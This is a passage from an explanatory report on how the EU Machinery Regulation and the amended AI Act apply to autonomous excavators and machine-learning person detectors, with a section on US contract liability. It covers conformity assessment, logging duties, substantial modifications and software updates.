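| Person detector with self-evolving behaviour, sold separately or built in | Always a notified body |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give a manufacturer who follows them a legal presumption of compliance. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or check a single machine. A developer that fits hundreds of identical systems would probably choose one of the first two, and a contractor with one converted excavator would choose the last.

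The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that the developer freezes after training so that it no longer changes in use. A broad reading includes the frozen network because machine learning produced its behaviour, while a narrow reading excludes it because its behaviour has stopped evolving.

The choice of reading matters most for built-in detectors. A frozen detector sold separately would still be on the list as a device for detecting people. It would probably need a notified body for now, since EUROGIP reports that harmonised standards for AI in machinery aren't available yet. If the developer built the same detector into an excavator, the narrow reading might let the developer assess it without a notified body. A frozen network can miss a kneeling worker as easily as one that is still learning, so developers should use a notified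 body whether the detector is sold separately or built in.

Software that controls digging stays off the list as long as it performs no safety function. But if a single end-to-end model handles both digging and avoiding people, the notified body would have to assess the whole model. A separate scanner with fixed logic is easier to assess, so the law gives developers a practical reason to build the independent safety layer.

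The Regulation allows a machine to learn while it works, within limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could be dangerous. The machine also may not act outside its defined task and space. An excavator could learn to fill its bucket in fewer passes, but it couldn't learn to shorten the distance at which it reacts to people from 7 metres to 4.

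### What the machine has to record

The control system must keep a log of interventions, and of each version of the safety software, for five years after the upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data on their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.

The regulation doesn't specify what the decision data must contain, and a developer could easily record too little. If the excavator logs only detections and stops, and the detector misses a surveyor, the log will look the same as if nobody had been there. Only the sensor data would reveal the miss. Eight cameras at an assumed 5 megabits per second each produce 18 gigabytes an hour, or 36 terabytes in a year of 2,000 working hours, which is a lot of data but can be stored on disks.

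These records serve only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provisions give an injured surveyor no right to them, and the developer may delete the decision data after a year.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act of 2024 is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that need an outside assessment. A person detector that uses machine learning would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

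*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to the part of the AI Act for products that have their own safety laws. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machines, covering the classification of high-risk systems, tests in real conditions, and some final provisions.

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the other duties, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover, among other things, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP points out that their effect depends on what the Commission writes.

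For about 18 months, manufacturers will therefore work under the Machinery Regulation without these detailed AI requirements. A person detector based on machine learning will need assessment by a notified body from January 2027, but there may be no specific rule on how well its training images must represent a muddy site at dusk. The move to the Machinery Regulation is not the only cause of this gap, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for AI in products to August 2028.

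Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. If neither exists, they still have to assess the risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to use current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology.

The Omnibus also changed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. The explanatory text excludes systems intended solely for automation or better performance. Digging software seems to meet the definition because its failure could swing a bucket into someone, but the explanatory text seems to exclude it because its purpose is automation.

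### An autonomy kit on an existing excavator

Suppose that in 2027 a developer adds cameras, a computer and electric valves to a five-year-old excavator so that it can dig with nobody in the cab. Anyone who carries out a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A change is substantial if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has reached the market or entered service.
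2. The original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The kit clearly meets the first three, since the excavator's maker designed it for an operator who can see people and let go of the lever. It meets the fourth if the new person detector has to act through the excavator's existing safety controls. If so, the developer becomes the manufacturer and must assess the whole excavator's risks, complete the conformity assessment, sign the declaration and keep the documents for ten years. If the detector has self-evolving behaviour, the developer also needs a notified body.

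If the developer only sells the kit and the contractor's mechanics install it, the contractor becomes the manufacturer. The exemption for people who modify their own machines covers only non-professional users. The developer remains responsible for any safety component it sells, but the contractor has to show that the detector stops this particular excavator in time, given its worn valves and swing brake. Few contractors could do that without the developer's test data, so they should get the data before buying the kit or have the developer install it.

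The fourth condition has a possible loophole. A developer could install a separate safety computer with its own valve in the pilot-oil line, leave the existing safety controls untouched, and argue that the modification isn't substantial, even though the cab is now empty. This is awkward because a separate safety system is also the better design. An authority might reply that adding a stop valve changes the safety control system, but the wording doesn't settle the matter.

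The threshold is lower for dealers and importers, who count as manufacturers if they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs the kit before selling the excavator therefore couldn't use the loophole, but a contractor who installs the same kit after the sale might.

### After a software update

Software changes can also be substantial modifications. How the regulation treats a software change depends mainly on who makes it and whether the manufacturer planned it. The right-hand column applies the regulation's tests and is not official guidance.

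| Update to the converted excavator | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The developer installs a retrained person detector, as it had planned | Not a substantial modification, but the developer has to make sure the machine still complies and keep its declaration up to date |
| The contractor cuts the detection distance from 12 metres to 8 to reduce false stops | The machine should block the change. If the contractor gets around the block, it may become the manufacturer |
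| Another firm adds software for lifting pipes | Probably substantial if the new task needs changes to the safety controls, in which case that firm becomes the manufacturer |

The word "planned" could weaken these rules, because a developer that promises continuous improvement might claim to have planned every future update. The regulation doesn't state how specific a plan has to be. A reasonable test would be whether the original risk assessment covered this kind of change and set limits for it, such as a maximum miss rate that no new version may exceed. A general promise to improve the software doesn't show which risks the developer has assessed.

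A certificate also covers only the version that the notified body examined. If the body examined version 4 and the excavator runs version 7, an authority could at least discover the mismatch from the five-year log.

### Contracts in the United States

OSHA appears to have no rule specifically for autonomous construction machines. According to a July 2026 legal article in the trade magazine AWCI Construction Dimensions, OSHA has no standards for robotics at all. Disputes about these machines therefore fall under general workplace-safety rules, contracts, negligence law and product-liability law.

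The American Institute of Architects' widely used standard contracts don't mention liability for autonomous equipment. The article illustrates the problem with a hypothetical accident in which a sensor glitch causes a driverless hauler to misjudge a worker's path and hit the worker in an area where people and vehicles mix. The worker sues the contractor and the owner, and OSHA cites the contractor.

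The contractor and owner then turn to the hauler's manufacturer, which replies that the contractor failed to separate people from vehicles and didn't give the system an up-to-date site plan. It also cites the disclaimers in its sales contract. The insurers refuse to pay, and the case goes on for years.

Software suppliers often limit their liability to the fees the customer has paid. If a customer paid $10,000 a month, for example, the cap after a year would be $120,000, while a serious injury can cost millions. The evidence may also be on the supplier's servers, where no one is automatically required to preserve it after an accident.

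AWCI Construction Dimensions recommends that contracts name who selected the machine, who may operate it, and who is responsible for software failures, wrong input data and misuse. The contracts should also raise suppliers' liability caps and require everyone to keep the logs. This is good advice, but a small subcontractor has little power to change a large supplier's terms, and the worker in the hypothetical accident isn't a party to these contracts.

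The Machinery Regulation governs compliance and leaves compensation for such an accident to other laws, but it would make some facts easier to establish. The manufacturer must describe the intended working areas and danger zones in the instructions, so a court could check whether the hauler was meant to work among people. The duty to detect people would also weaken a manufacturer's defence that keeping people away from the machine was entirely the contractor's job.

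### Arguments for and against assessment before use

The main argument for assessing a machine beforehand is that waiting for accidents is a bad way to test it. Accidents can cause permanent injuries, and a developer would need millions of hours without an accident to prove a low accident rate from its record. An outside assessor can also read confidential test results that a surveyor on the site never sees. The public doesn't know whether anyone independent has assessed Bedrock's excavators this way.

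Industry groups object to the cost of assessment. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of double assessment under two laws, which by its own estimate saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure covers duplicate work that the Omnibus has removed, so it doesn't show that a single assessment costs too much.

Delay is a more serious objection, because people may have to work near machines with an old detector while a better one awaits approval. If ten people a day approach each of 100 excavators, and the detector misses one person in 1,000, the fleet averages one miss a day. If an update would halve that rate, a 30-day review would lead to 15 extra misses.

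But suppose a fraction p of updates contain a hidden fault that makes the detector miss one person in 100, and that without a review nobody notices for 30 days. Each faulty update then adds 270 misses. A review that catches these faults prevents more misses than it causes if

270p > 15(1 − p)

which holds when more than about 5 percent of updates are faulty. If the review takes only three days, the threshold drops to about 0.6 percent. (All these figures are illustrative.) The objection is therefore a good reason to make reviews fast, for example by agreeing on a fixed set of tests in advance, but a weak reason to skip them. Under the Omnibus, member states may also allow tests of high-risk AI in real conditions before the full assessment, if they first adopt a framework with safeguards.

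Assessors certify a machine without assessing the site where it will work, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The same excavator can be safe in an open field and dangerous beside a trench in wet clay, and its certificate doesn't show site hazards such as a buried gas main. The regulation requires the manufacturer to consider foreseeable conditions of use and state the intended working areas. It doesn't require anyone to inspect the site before the machine starts work, although member states may add their own rules on how people use machines.

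The Machinery Regulation treats several machines as one machine if someone arranges and controls them to work as a whole, and the risk assessment has to include the risks from their interaction. A contractor who connects an excavator and three driverless dump trucks through one control system could therefore become the manufacturer of the combination, even if each machine already has a CE mark. The contractor would have to show, for example, that a stop command also halts any truck whose continued movement would be dangerous.
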